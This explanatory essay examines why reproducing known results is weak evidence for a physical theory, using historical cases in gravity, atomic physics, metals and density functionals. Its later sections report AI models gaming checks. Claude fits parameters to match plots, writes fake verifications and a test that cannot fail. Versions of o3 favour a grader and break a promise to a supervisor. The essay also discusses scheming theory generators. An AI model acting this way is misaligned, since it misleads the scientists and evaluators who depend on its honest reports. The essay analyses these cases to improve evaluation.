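| Whitehead | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 43.0 |

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a theory that describes gravity with a single number at each point of spacetime. He did so shortly before Einstein completed general relativity. The theory recovers Newton's theory, but it predicts that Mercury's orbit precesses backwards and that gravity does not bend light.

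A more flexible version can fix only one of these failures. *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010) examines a family of such theories that contains an adjustable function. If a₂ is the function's second coefficient, Mercury's orbit turns by −(1 + a₂)/6 of Einstein's value, so setting a₂ to −7 gives his full 43 seconds of arc. But every theory in the family predicts that light passes the Sun without bending, so one measurement showing that it bends rules them all out.

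Other families are harder to eliminate because they include Einstein's predictions as a special case. The Brans–Dicke theory of 1961 adds a field whose influence shrinks as a constant, ω, grows. In this theory, γ equals (1 + ω)/(2 + ω). In 2002 researchers timed radio signals that passed close to the Sun on their way between the Earth and the Cassini spacecraft. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) reports that they found γ − 1 to be (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵. According to *Exploring Scalarized Einstein-Gauss-Bonnet Theories Through the Lens of Parametrized Post-Newtonian Formalism* (2025), ω must therefore exceed 43,500. The theory remains possible, but only in a form whose predictions for the solar system are almost identical to Einstein's.

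The same happens to New General Relativity, which describes gravity as twisting of spacetime instead of curvature. The formulas in *Classical tests of New General Relativity* (2026) give γ = 1 − ⅔(k − 2), where k is a constant, so the Cassini result requires k to equal 2 to within about one part in 10,000.

Even a very precise measurement of γ may not help test a particular theory. Quadratic gravity adds two kinds of massive particle to Einstein's theory. *Parameterized Post-Newtonian Analysis of Quadratic Gravity and Solar System Constraints* (2026) shows that if their masses are equal, γ is exactly 1 at every distance. In that case, Mercury's orbit is a better test. Laser measurements of the Moon's orbit measure β more precisely, but Mercury's orbit restricts the theory more because the extra forces have a short range and Mercury is closer to the Sun.

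### Whitehead's theory and the limits of the classic tests

In 1922 the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published a theory of gravity with no free parameters. In it, spacetime has a fixed, flat background, and each mass contributes separately to the gravitational field. Arthur Eddington soon noticed that the field outside a single point mass at rest is exactly the same as in Einstein's theory, written with a different time coordinate. Whitehead's theory therefore makes the same predictions as Einstein's for the bending of light, Mercury's orbit, the effect of gravity on clocks and the delay of radar signals. The two theories also agree for a rotating mass.

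In *Whitehead's Principle of Relativity*, the mathematician J. L. Synge went through the facts that Einstein's theory explains and concluded that Whitehead's theory accounts for them too. For decades, philosophers discussed whether anything besides taste could decide between the two theories.

The classic tests all concern the field of one dominant body. Whitehead's theory and general relativity differ when several bodies matter, or when a body's size does, so measurements in those cases could decide between them. Gibbons and Will describe five such tests in *On the Multiple Deaths of Whitehead's Theory of Gravity*, and Whitehead's theory fails them all.

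| Observation | What Whitehead's theory predicts | Size of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tides in the solid Earth | The strength of gravity depends on direction, because of the Galaxy's mass | At least 100 times the experimental limit |
| Laser ranging to the Moon | The Earth and Moon fall towards the Sun at different rates | 400 times the limit |
| The LAGEOS II satellite | The Earth's size causes an extra shift in the orbit | A factor of 10 |
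| The orbit of a binary pulsar (two dense stars, one of which emits regular pulses) | The orbit gains energy instead of losing it | About 10,000 times, in the wrong direction |
| The motion of the same pair as a whole | The pair accelerates itself | A million times the limit |

The full post-Newtonian framework has ten parameters, so a theory can have the right β and γ and still fail badly. The difference between the Earth's fall and the Moon's depends on 4β − γ − 3 plus terms containing the other parameters. Both Einstein's theory and Whitehead's give zero for 4β − γ − 3, but the other terms vanish only in Einstein's. In Whitehead's they add up to −⅓.

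Will published the argument about tides in 1971. Defenders replied that nobody knew exactly how matter was distributed in the Galaxy, so its effects might cancel out. Gibbons and Will repeated the calculation with a model of the Galaxy that included dark matter, and the effect was still far too large.

### Forces that fade in dense matter

In some theories, the new effects are weakest where people have tested gravity. Many physicists suspect that dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, is a field that changes over time. *Exact analytic solutions for the n=1 chameleon field in planar systems* (2026) reports renewed interest in this idea because results from DESI, a galaxy survey, favour a changing dark energy. Such a field would usually exert a force between masses, which solar system measurements seem to rule out. *Theories of Dark Energy with Screening Mechanisms* (Khoury,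 2010) reviews ways to hide the force locally.

In *chameleon* theories, the field φ takes the value that minimises

Λ⁴⁺ⁿ/φⁿ + bρφ/M

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, b is the strength of the coupling to matter, M is a fixed mass, and Λ and n are constants. Higher density pushes φ to a smaller value, where the curve is steeper and the particle that carries the force is heavier. A heavier particle gives the force a shorter range. If n is 1, the range is proportional to ρ^(−3/4). With b equal to 1 and Λ chosen to match dark energy, it comes to less than a tenth of a millimetre in rock, but hundreds of light years at the average density of matter in the universe. Only a thin outer layer of the Earth or the Sun then contributes to the force outside, so planets and spacecraft hardly feel it.

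Another type of field, the symmetron, stops coupling to matter where the density is high. *Symmetron Fields* (2010) describes a version whose force is as strong as gravity over millions of light years but that still passes local tests. The Vainshtein mechanism similarly suppresses the extra force from a massive graviton in the region close to the Sun.

*Tests of Chameleon Gravity* (2017) acknowledges that physicists designed screening mechanisms to evade conventional tests of gravity. Agreement with the Cassini measurement is therefore weak evidence for a screened theory, because its designers used the solar system results to build it. But screened theories also make predictions elsewhere. For instance, a symmetron would make small galaxies fall differently from large ones. Experimenters have also looked for chameleon forces on small objects in vacuum chambers, where there is little matter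 to suppress the field.

These experiments have excluded many versions. *Bounds on screened dark energy from near-Earth space-based measurements* (2025) finds that values of b between roughly 1 and 100 remain possible when n is 1 or more. *Imprints of screened dark energy on nonlocal quantum correlations* (2025) reports that, for n = 1, sensors that detect tiny forces on levitated objects have recently excluded most of that range. But *Testing Screened Modified Gravity* (2022) notes that a larger n generally makes the screening more effective and the limits weaker. A defender can therefore choose a larger n when one version fails.

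### Modified Newtonian dynamics

A theory with an adjustable function has even more room. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than Newton's laws predict from the visible matter. Most astronomers attribute this to unseen dark matter, but in 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the laws instead. In his theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, the actual acceleration is g = νg_N, where g_N is Newton's value. The factor ν depends on how g_N compares with a new constant, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared:

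- when g_N is much larger than a₀, ν approaches 1
- when g_N is much smaller than a₀, ν approaches √(a₀/g_N)

The first limit recovers Newton's laws in the solar system. In the second, the acceleration far from a mass M is √(GMa₀)/r. Setting this equal to v²/r for a circular orbit gives v⁴ = GMa₀, so the speed is the same at every distance, as astronomers observe in many galaxies.

The two limits do not determine the values of ν between them. At g_N = a₀, three commonly used functions give ν = 1.27, 1.58 and 1.62. Astronomers choose among these functions by fitting them to the rotation of galaxies, so the details of that fit are partly a calibration.

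The freedom is limited because the same function has to work everywhere. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (Cookson, Banik and colleagues, 2026) explains that galaxies require a gradual transition between the two regimes. But in the usual versions of MOND, a gradual transition would slightly disturb Saturn's orbit, even though the Sun's pull there is about 540,000 times a₀. Radio tracking of Cassini showed no such disturbance. Cookson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that puts the conflict between the Saturn and galaxy data at 8.7 standard errors.

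Astronomers are also testing MOND on wide binaries, pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Their accelerations are as low as those in the outskirts of galaxies, but the pairs are too small for dark matter to affect them noticeably. *Probing the nature of gravity in the low-acceleration limit* (2025) puts the expected boost to gravity at a factor of about 1.4 once the Milky Way's pull is included, which would make the stars about 20 per cent faster. Their orbits take hundreds of thousands of years and the most widely used data from the Gaia space telescope span 34 months, so astronomers have to compare the speeds of many pairs.

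The results conflict. Cookson and colleagues found no 20 per cent increase, and in their cleanest sample Newton's theory was up to 1,500 times as likely as MOND. Chae and Yoon's *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* (2026) found an anomaly at more than five standard errors, in line with earlier studies that found boosts of 1.3 to 1.6.

Much of the dispute is about which pairs to include. Each group divides a pair's speed across the sky by the speed of a circular Newtonian orbit. Cookson and colleagues discard pairs whose ratio is too uncertain. Chae and Yoon simulated stars that obey Newton's laws and showed that, with typical errors, this rule removes too many fast pairs at large separations, which could hide a real boost. They also point out that only 61 pairs in the Cookson sample had accelerations low enough to test MOND. A sample with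 eight times as many showed the anomaly at more than three standard errors.

Cookson and colleagues, however, argue that other studies include pairs that are not simple binaries. A hidden third star or a chance encounter can produce a high speed. In one data set, a MOND-like signal appeared when the analysis allowed ratios up to 5 but disappeared when the limit was 2.5, which is still above the maximum of about 1.7 that MOND orbits should reach.

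Also measuring the stars' motion towards or away from the Earth has not settled the matter. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) found no deviation from Newton's theory, but cites another study of 36 pairs that found a boost of about 1.6. In October, Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026) fitted Newtonian orbits to 65 of 70 pairs in *Orbital Parameters for 65 Wide Binary Systems*, and had independent reasons to think the other five were not stable binaries. The speeds agreed with Newton's theory to within about 5 per cent, even for the pairs with low accelerations, and the team concluded that the sample requires no new physics.

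Better data arrived on 2 December 2026 with Gaia's fourth data release. It lists more than 22.8 million pairs of stars bound by gravity (HuffPost Greece's *Μαύρες τρύπες «κρυμμένες» στον Γαλαξία* (2026)), and the uncertainty in the stars' motion across the sky is almost three times smaller (ERR Novaator's *Gaia teleskoop tõi avalikkuse ette ajaloo täpseima Linnutee 3D-kaardi*). *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) had already set out a protocol for analysing the release, which should make it harder to choose the rules of the analysis after seeing the result.

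### Why heavy particles leave so few traces

In the cases so far, someone chose a formula or a function that had the right limits. Many theories have the right limits without any such choice, because low-energy physics depends on very little of what happens at high energies.

Suppose that two particles interact by exchanging a heavy particle of mass M, to which they couple with strength g. If Q is the momentum they exchange, in units where the speed of light is 1, the strength of the interaction is proportional to

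g²/(M² + Q²) = (g²/M²)(1 − Q²/M² + …)

At low energies, an experiment measures only the ratio g²/M². A theory with twice the coupling and twice the mass gives the same answer except for the correction. In the radioactive decay of a neutron, the heavy particle is the W boson, whose mass corresponds to about 80 billion electronvolts. Q is only around a million electronvolts, so the correction is about 1.5 parts in ten billion. Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory described such decays well even though it had no W boson. Physicists first produced the W boson in 1983, at a collider with enough energy to make it.

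Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a general version of this in 1975. In a wide class of theories, heavy particles affect low-energy experiments only by changing the values of constants that experimenters have to measure anyway, and by adding corrections that shrink as a power of the energy divided by the heavy mass. This is called *decoupling*, and it can fail when a particle is heavy because it couples strongly. It fails for the top quark, and physicists used the quark's indirect effects to estimate its mass before they discovered it in 1995.

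Decoupling allows physicists to describe heavy particles without knowing what they are. They build an *effective theory* by taking the Standard Model of particle physics and adding every further interaction that its particles and symmetries allow. For most purposes, the most important additions are those of "dimension six", whose effects shrink as 1/Λ², where Λ is now the energy scale of the new physics. According to *Renormalization Group Evolution of the Standard Model Dimension Six Operators I* (2013), there are 59 types of them if the number of protons and similar particles never changes. Most types have many versions because matter particles come in three generations, and *Renormalization Group Evolution of the Standard Model Dimension Six Operators III* (Alonso, 2013) gives a total of 2,499 parameters.

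A deeper theory that leads to the Standard Model also determines these 2,499 numbers. Two such theories could disagree about all of them and still both recover the Standard Model's confirmed predictions. If Λ is ten trillion electronvolts, their predictions for an experiment at a hundred billion electronvolts would differ by about one part in 10,000. If Λ is the energy at which quantum gravity should become important, the difference would be less than one part in 10³⁰ even in a collider with a hundred times the energy of that experiment.

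Gravity is similar. String theory leads to Einstein's equations at large distances, but so does any theory that obeys relativity and quantum mechanics and in which a single massless particle of the graviton's type carries the long-range force. If these theories have the same massless particles, they also give the same first quantum correction to Newton's force at long range. Recovering these results shows that a theory of quantum gravity contains such a particle, which is an achievement, but the theory could still be wrong about very short distances.

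### The right formula from the wrong atom

In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived a correct formula from a wrong picture of the atom. Many lines in hydrogen's spectrum are groups of closely spaced lines, a pattern known as the *fine structure*. Bohr's 1913 theory did not explain it. Sommerfeld allowed the electron's orbit to be an ellipse and applied special relativity, which makes the ellipse slowly rotate, much as Mercury's orbit does. He then required two quantities to be whole multiples of Planck's constant, one for the motion around the nucleus and one for the motion towards and away from it.

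Barley, Ruffing and Suslov (2025), in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective*, work through the derivation. For hydrogen the resulting energies are approximately

E = −(hcR/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − ¾)]

where n is Bohr's number, k is a whole number from 1 to n that sets the shape of the ellipse, and α is about 1/137. For n = 2 the formula gives two energies that differ by about 45 millionths of an electronvolt. The formula also matched the measured spectrum of helium atoms that had lost one electron, as *Spin* (2008) recounts.

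Electrons do not follow elliptical orbits, however, and Sommerfeld left out *spin*, the electron's built-in angular momentum, which nobody had yet discovered. Erwin Schrödinger's relativistic equation replaced the orbits with waves but still left out spin, and its prediction was worse than Sommerfeld's. *The Dirac equation* (2025) explains that the equation gave half-integers where Sommerfeld had whole numbers. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation included both waves and spin, and it produced exactly Sommerfeld's energies.

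| Theory | Waves? | Spin? | Values in place of k for n = 2 | Predicted splitting, relative to Dirac's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld, 1916 | No | No | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Schrödinger's relativistic equation | Yes | No | ½ and 1½ | 8/3 |
| Dirac, 1928 | Yes | Yes | 1 and 2 | 1 |

Treating the electron as a wave shifts the quantum number k by a half, and spin shifts it by another half, making it a whole number again. Sommerfeld had left out both, and the two omissions cancelled. According to *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024), Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle, while Schrödinger considered it an accident.

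The philosopher Peter Vickers argues that the success was more than luck, because Sommerfeld's theory shared enough mathematical structure with Dirac's to give the right energies, and the parts it lacked make no difference to this formula. If he is right, the success was evidence for that structure, but not for elliptical orbits.

*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) presents a case that is harder to defend in this way. In 1900 Paul Drude treated the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls to explain why good conductors of electricity also conduct heat well. The ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same for most metals, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. In Drude's theory this number is proportional to v²C, where v is the typical speed of the electrons and C is the heat needed to warm them by one degree. His theory correctly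 makes the number independent of the metal and gives a value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is the right order of magnitude.

At room temperature, Drude's value for the factor v² is about 100 times too small, and his value for C is about 100 times too large. He also made a factor-of-two mistake, which brought his published answer closer to the measurements. Sommerfeld's quantum theory of metals, published in 1928, corrected both factors and gave 2.44 × 10⁻⁸. Correcting only one would have made the prediction about 100 times too large or too small, so a theory can become more accurate about electrons while becoming less accurate about the result an evaluator is checking.

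### What exposed each theory

Measuring C separately reveals Drude's errors. If each atom of a metal contributes one free electron, Drude's electrons should take up heat as the atoms of helium gas do, adding 12.5 joules per degree to the heat needed to warm a mole of the metal. The vibrations of the metal's atoms account for about 25 joules per degree, so the total should be about 37, but most metals need only about 25.

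Sommerfeld's atom gave wrong predictions for atoms in a magnetic field. The old theory predicted that each spectral line would split into three, but many split into more. The two yellow lines of sodium, for example, split into four and six. *One hundred years ago Alfred Landé unriddled the Anomalous Zeeman Effect* (2022) describes how this effect remained a mystery until physicists discovered spin in 1925. The old theory also gave the wrong number of lines in the fine structure, allowing three components in hydrogen's red line where Dirac's theory allows five. By then the old theory had become "a lamentable hodgepodge", according to the historian Max Jammer (quoted in *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics*, 2025).

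Some of this evidence was available from the start.

| Theory | Evidence against it | Did scientists have the evidence when the theory appeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Drude's metals, 1900 | Heat needed to warm metals | Yes, since 1819 |
| Nordström's gravity, 1912–13 | Mercury's orbit | Yes, since 1859 |
| | Bending of light | No, not until 1919 |
| Sommerfeld's atom, 1916 | Splitting of lines in a magnetic field | Yes, since the 1890s |
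| Whitehead's gravity, 1922 | Tides, the Moon, a satellite and a pulsar | No |
| Fermi's theory as a complete account, 1934 | Production of the W boson | No |
| MOND, 1983 | Saturn's orbit combined with the rotation of galaxies; wide binaries are in dispute | No |
| Some chameleon theories, 2000s | Forces on small objects in a vacuum | No |

The theories of Drude, Nordström and Sommerfeld recovered some impressive results but contradicted other known results, so a recovery test that covered the whole domain would have found the contradictions. Scientists had reasons to be patient at the time. Some astronomers attributed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to dust near the Sun, and physicists could hope that a later version of Sommerfeld's theory would explain the magnetic splitting. Whitehead's theory and Fermi's could have passed even a thorough test when they appeared. To show that these two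 were wrong, scientists needed measurements under new conditions, which for Whitehead's theory came about fifty years later.

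## What changes when the theory's producer is trained or motivated to pass?

A pass is weaker evidence when the theory comes from a process that favours passing whether or not the theory is right. The *theory generator* is the person, program or AI model that produces candidate theories. It may try thousands of candidates and keep only those that pass, it may have been rewarded in training for agreeing with known results, or it may intend to deceive. Wrong theories pass more often in all three cases, but only a deceptive generator hides its errors on purpose.

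### Choosing from many candidates

Suppose that each wrong theory has a probability q of passing by luck. If a generator tries N wrong theories, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The table assumes that q is 0.1 per cent and that a right theory always passes. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that at least one candidate passes if the set includes a right theory, divided by the probability that at least one passes if it does not.

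| Candidates tried | Chance that a wrong one passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.00005 |

After 10,000 tries, a pass is almost no evidence that the theory is correct. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5 per cent over that many tries, the test could let through no more than about five in every million wrong theories.

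Passing the test still makes a theory more likely to be right, but an evaluator can easily overestimate how much. Suppose that exactly one of the 10,000 candidates is right. About ten wrong ones pass along with it, so a passing theory picked at random has about a one-in-ten chance of being right, up from one in 10,000 before the test. An evaluator who sees only that theory might treat it like a serious theorist's proposal and start from a 1 per cent chance. Multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives a 91 per cent chance that the theory is right, which is far too high.

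In practice, the candidates are rarely independent. Ten thousand variations on one idea tend to pass or fail together, which makes a false pass less likely than the table suggests, but a generator that learns from each failure makes a false pass more likely. The evaluator may not know how many candidates there were. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard University, raised this problem in a 2026 account published by Anthropic. He found the successes of autonomous "AI scientists" somewhat forced, because their developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and define the best one as interesting.

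### ALBERT and the mass of the W boson

*Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) presents ALBERT, a program that combines selection with training. A neural network generates theories of particles as strings of symbols, under a grammar that permits only well-formed theories, of which there are more than 10⁵⁰. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They rewarded mathematical consistency first, then agreement with experiment.

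The experimental reward depended only on the mass of the W boson, which the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) measured as 80.447 ± 0.042 billion electronvolts (GeV). A theory that missed this value by one standard error scored 5 points, and one that missed by five standard errors scored 0.18. For each candidate theory, an optimiser tried up to 1,000 settings of the free parameters and kept the best.

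The researchers told ALBERT the symmetry group of the Standard Model and the charges and masses of the particles known before 1990. They left out the top quark, the tau neutrino and the Higgs boson. ALBERT found six structurally different theories among 320 candidates in the final stage, and all six included a top quark. The best matched the W mass to within about 0.015 GeV.

That match is very weak evidence for the theory, because both the reward and the optimiser aimed at it. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that one measurement cannot discriminate among theories with several free parameters. They attribute most of the discrimination to the consistency rules. One rule concerns hypercharge, a quantity related to electric charge. For the left-handed particles that the weak force groups in pairs, the hypercharges must add up to zero. The pair containing the tau particle has −½, and quarks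 come in three colours, so a quark pair with hypercharge ⅙ balances it:

3 × ⅙ − ½ = 0

The members of such a quark pair have electric charges of ⅔ and −⅓. The bottom quark has −⅓, so there must be a partner with ⅔, the top quark. This is a genuine inference, but it depends on the symmetry group in the prompt, not on the W mass.

The masses of the missing particles were left over as a test, since the reward did not use any direct measurement of them.

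| Particle | ALBERT's mass (GeV) | Measured mass (GeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Top quark | 178.9 ± 5.0 | 172.52 ± 0.33 |
| Higgs boson | 146.9 ± 17.4 | 125.20 ± 0.11 |

Both values are too high by about 1.3 times the stated uncertainty, which is reasonable agreement. But that uncertainty is only the spread among 100 runs of the optimiser. In the Standard Model, a heavier top quark raises the predicted W mass and a heavier Higgs boson lowers it, so many pairs of masses fit equally well. The pair the optimiser returns probably depends partly on the grid of values it searches.

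The researchers trained the network from scratch on 100,000 randomly generated theories, so it could not have reproduced the Standard Model from memory. But the researchers knew the answer when they chose the grammar, the prompt and a reward that disfavours unnecessary particles. The two masses were therefore held out from the network's training, but less clearly from its design.

### Density functionals that fit energies

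Chemists have decades of experience with theories adjusted to match known results. Most calculations on molecules use *density functional theory*, which works from the electron density, the number of electrons per unit volume at each point. In principle an exact rule, called a functional, assigns an energy to every density, and the true density has the lowest energy. Nobody knows the exact form of one part of this rule, the exchange–correlation energy, so chemists approximate it. The simplest approximation for exchange is −C∫ρ^(4/3), where ρ is the density and C is a known constant. Many newer functionals have dozens of coefficients, which their designers fit mainly to accurate energies.

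A functional also predicts a density, because a program searches for the density that gives the lowest energy. Fitting to energies restricts this density only weakly. *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (Chen, Truhlar and He, 2026) explains that a small error in the density changes the energy only in proportion to the error's square. The energy error from a functional's formula can also cancel the energy error from its wrong density, as two errors cancelled in Drude's theory of metals.

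Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017) used densities as a separate test in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*. They calculated the densities of 14 atoms and ions with 128 functionals from different decades and compared them with highly accurate densities. They also compared the density's slope and the rate at which the slope changes, and ranked each functional by its largest error. Densities improved until the early 2000s and then began to get worse, while energies kept improving.

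The chemist Kasper Kepp disputed the conclusion in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional"* (2017). He pointed out that the downturn came from nine functionals, all from one research group and almost all from 2011 and 2012. Ten of the 14 test systems had charges between +3 and +8, which ordinary chemistry never produces. Medvedev and colleagues also took the energy errors from other molecules, so they had not compared energy and density for the same systems.

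Kepp compared functionals' errors in energy with their errors in density. Removing the two outer electrons from a B⁺ ion takes 63.085 electronvolts. B3LYP, a popular functional, was off by 0.03 electronvolts, and the worst functional Kepp tried was off by 0.28. For most functionals, the errors in energy and density grew together as the ions became more highly charged. M06-2X did well on both, although it had ranked low earlier, mainly because of the rate at which the slopes of its density change.

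It is also unclear how to score an electron density. *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT* (Sim, Song and Burke, 2018) discusses approximations whose relative error in the energy approaches zero as the number of electrons grows. The true density also develops finer ripples, which the approximations miss. A score that compares densities point by point would penalise the missing ripples even if the averages agreed, and so would mark down a theory whose energies are becoming more accurate.

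Kepp's objections are good reasons not to conclude that the whole field went wrong, but they do not show that fitting energies better makes a functional better in general. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) tested functionals from several decades on solids. For copper, the functionals' average errors in energy were larger than those of a simple approximation from 1992.

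In a more direct experiment, Chen and colleagues used small neural networks to correct two older functionals, PBE and SCAN. They trained one version of each network on six energies and the other on the same energies plus 11 accurate densities. The table gives the average energy errors for 103 molecules and the average density errors for 98.

| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Density error (thousandths of an atomic unit) |
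|---|---|---|
| PBE, uncorrected | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE, trained on energies | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE, trained on both | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN, uncorrected | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN, trained on energies | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN, trained on both | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Training on energies alone made both densities worse, as well as SCAN's energies for the 103 molecules. Six energies are very few for a network with about 2,300 parameters, but the team also refitted MN15, a conventional functional that Truhlar and He helped develop, to 1,500 energies. When they added a restriction on densities, the refitted functional's average density error on 145 other systems was 22 times lower than MN15's, and its predictions of energies outside the fit improved too.

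Developers of machine-learned functionals now build in some *exact constraints*, properties that theorists have proved for the exact functional without knowing its formula. Microsoft's functional Skala, which Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, is size-consistent, scales correctly at high density, and never gives an energy below a known lower limit. It enforces that limit by multiplying the simple exchange formula by a learned factor with fixed bounds. Skala would meet these constraints whatever its training data contained, so meeting them is no evidence that it has learned the right energies.

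A functional can satisfy the constraints and still make many errors. Kulaev, Ryabov and colleagues (2026), who present a rival functional in *ROSE*, repeated the test on small atoms and ions. The densities from Skala's first version were about as good as those from leading conventional functionals. Version 1.1, trained on about 400,000 energy differences instead of 150,000, cut the error on a standard collection of chemical energies from 3.9 to 2.8 kilocalories per mole. But its densities were much worse, and for four highly charged ions the calculation did not converge. On four sets of laboratory measurements, the average error barely fell, from 2.34 to 2.30.

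Luise and colleagues report that energies and densities improved together in the last stage of Skala's training. They judged densities by the dipole moments of molecules, which measure how unevenly charge is spread, so their result does not contradict the result for ions. Kepp's doubts about whether such ions are relevant also apply here.

### Agreement without a derivation

Chemists fit the coefficients of functionals openly, but an AI model that writes out a long calculation can produce agreement in ways that are harder to see. In December 2025, Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about collisions between electrons and positrons. The shape of the resulting spray of particles is described by a number called the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at one value of this number, and the task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave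 only written instructions, and the work took two weeks and more than 110 drafts.

An early draft looked professional, and its curves agreed with simulations. When Schwartz checked the details, it turned out that Claude had

- adjusted parameters until the plots matched, instead of looking for the errors
- left out a source of uncertainty that seemed too large, and smoothed the resulting curve
- written supposed verifications of the formulas, using coefficients that did not appear in the paper
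- asserted without a derivation that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in direct proportion to its energy, although the change depends on the square of a momentum.

In one case Claude produced a recovery test that could not fail. The improved prediction should turn into the ordinary one when a correction factor equals 1, but Claude had simplified the program so that it just multiplied the ordinary prediction by that factor. Setting the factor to 1 therefore returned the ordinary prediction, even though the formula was wrong.

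The most serious error was in the paper's central formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first, and needed hours to confirm the problem. When Schwartz told Claude which standard checks to do, including whether the result had the right limits, they exposed more errors. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini recalculated the steps and caught others, but Schwartz found a few terms that all three models had missed. The corrected plot looked similar to the one Claude had faked, so looking at the faked plot alone could not have revealed the problem.

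This is one physicist's account of one project, using a model that is now a year old. But Schwartz knew the subject well enough to check every step, and the account documents false agreement in real theoretical work.

### Training that favours the grader

Schwartz noticed that Claude, when pressed, "would just give me the answer I seemed to want". The account cannot establish why. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic *grader* scores a model's outputs. A model trained this way may learn to do the task or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behaviour is the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

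*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how *reward-seeking* a model is, meaning how far it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies should use the style they learned users prefer if the model works for its users, and the style they learned the grader prefers if it is reward-seeking.

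They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's model o3, taken from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more strongly, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. The versions differed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

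| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test under that condition alone would have suggested that training had improved it.

The method also worked on models with known preferences. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the measurement identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

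If the same tendency extends to theoretical physics, a model that expects a reward for recovering Newton's laws may try to make its theory appear to recover them. Whether it reports a limit in which the theory fails may depend on whether it thinks the grader values such reports. Højmark and colleagues did not test this. They studied coding tasks, limited their claims to those tasks, and used intermediate versions of o3.

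### A generator that intends to deceive

A model can try to please a grader without planning to deceive people about a theory. A reward-seeking model may value approval for its own sake or pursue it to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. Having another goal gives it a clearer motive for long-term deception, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same team, explains that their definition does not separate the two cases. Schwartz's account also leaves open whether Claude planned to deceive. Claude conceded its faults when Schwartz pointed them out, and a habit of producing the expected answer would explain those faults without any such plan.

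OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with hidden agendas in controlled tests of several leading models. But there appears to be no published case of an AI model planning to mislead evaluators about a scientific theory. A missing or false limit would not establish such a case, because researchers would also have to show that the model knew the limit failed and concealed this to get the theory accepted.

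Such a generator would still weaken the recovery test considerably. An honest theorist's mistakes don't depend on which results an evaluator will check, so success with some limits is evidence about others. Suppose a theory has 100 limits and gets half of them wrong. If an evaluator picks ten at random, the chance that all ten are right is about one in 1,700. If the generator picks them, it can always choose ten that are right, which provide almost no evidence about the other 90. A generator that knows the tests in advance can also choose a theory whose errors lie outside them.

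A producer trained or motivated to pass the test cannot easily make a false limit survive an independent recalculation. If a theory's equations give mv² for the kinetic energy of a slow body, anyone who expands them correctly will get mv² instead of the correct ½mv², however convincing the printed derivation is. But the recalculation can fail if the people or programs doing it miss the same errors, as the three models in Schwartz's project sometimes did.

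The generator will also find it hard to fit results that it did not know evaluators would use. If a theory is wrong about a tenth of the established results, and evaluators draw 20 of those results at random after the theory is final, the theory has only a 12 per cent chance of matching all 20. The generator could improve that chance only by making the theory right about more of the established results, which would leave fewer places for an error.

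## What has the test shown about physics produced with AI?

Physicists have been most successful at checking AI results within an accepted theory. The theory already determines the right answer, so they can test a proposed formula even if they could not have found it themselves. A new theory is harder to judge because its author also chooses the assumptions that lead to the known results.

### A formula for gluons

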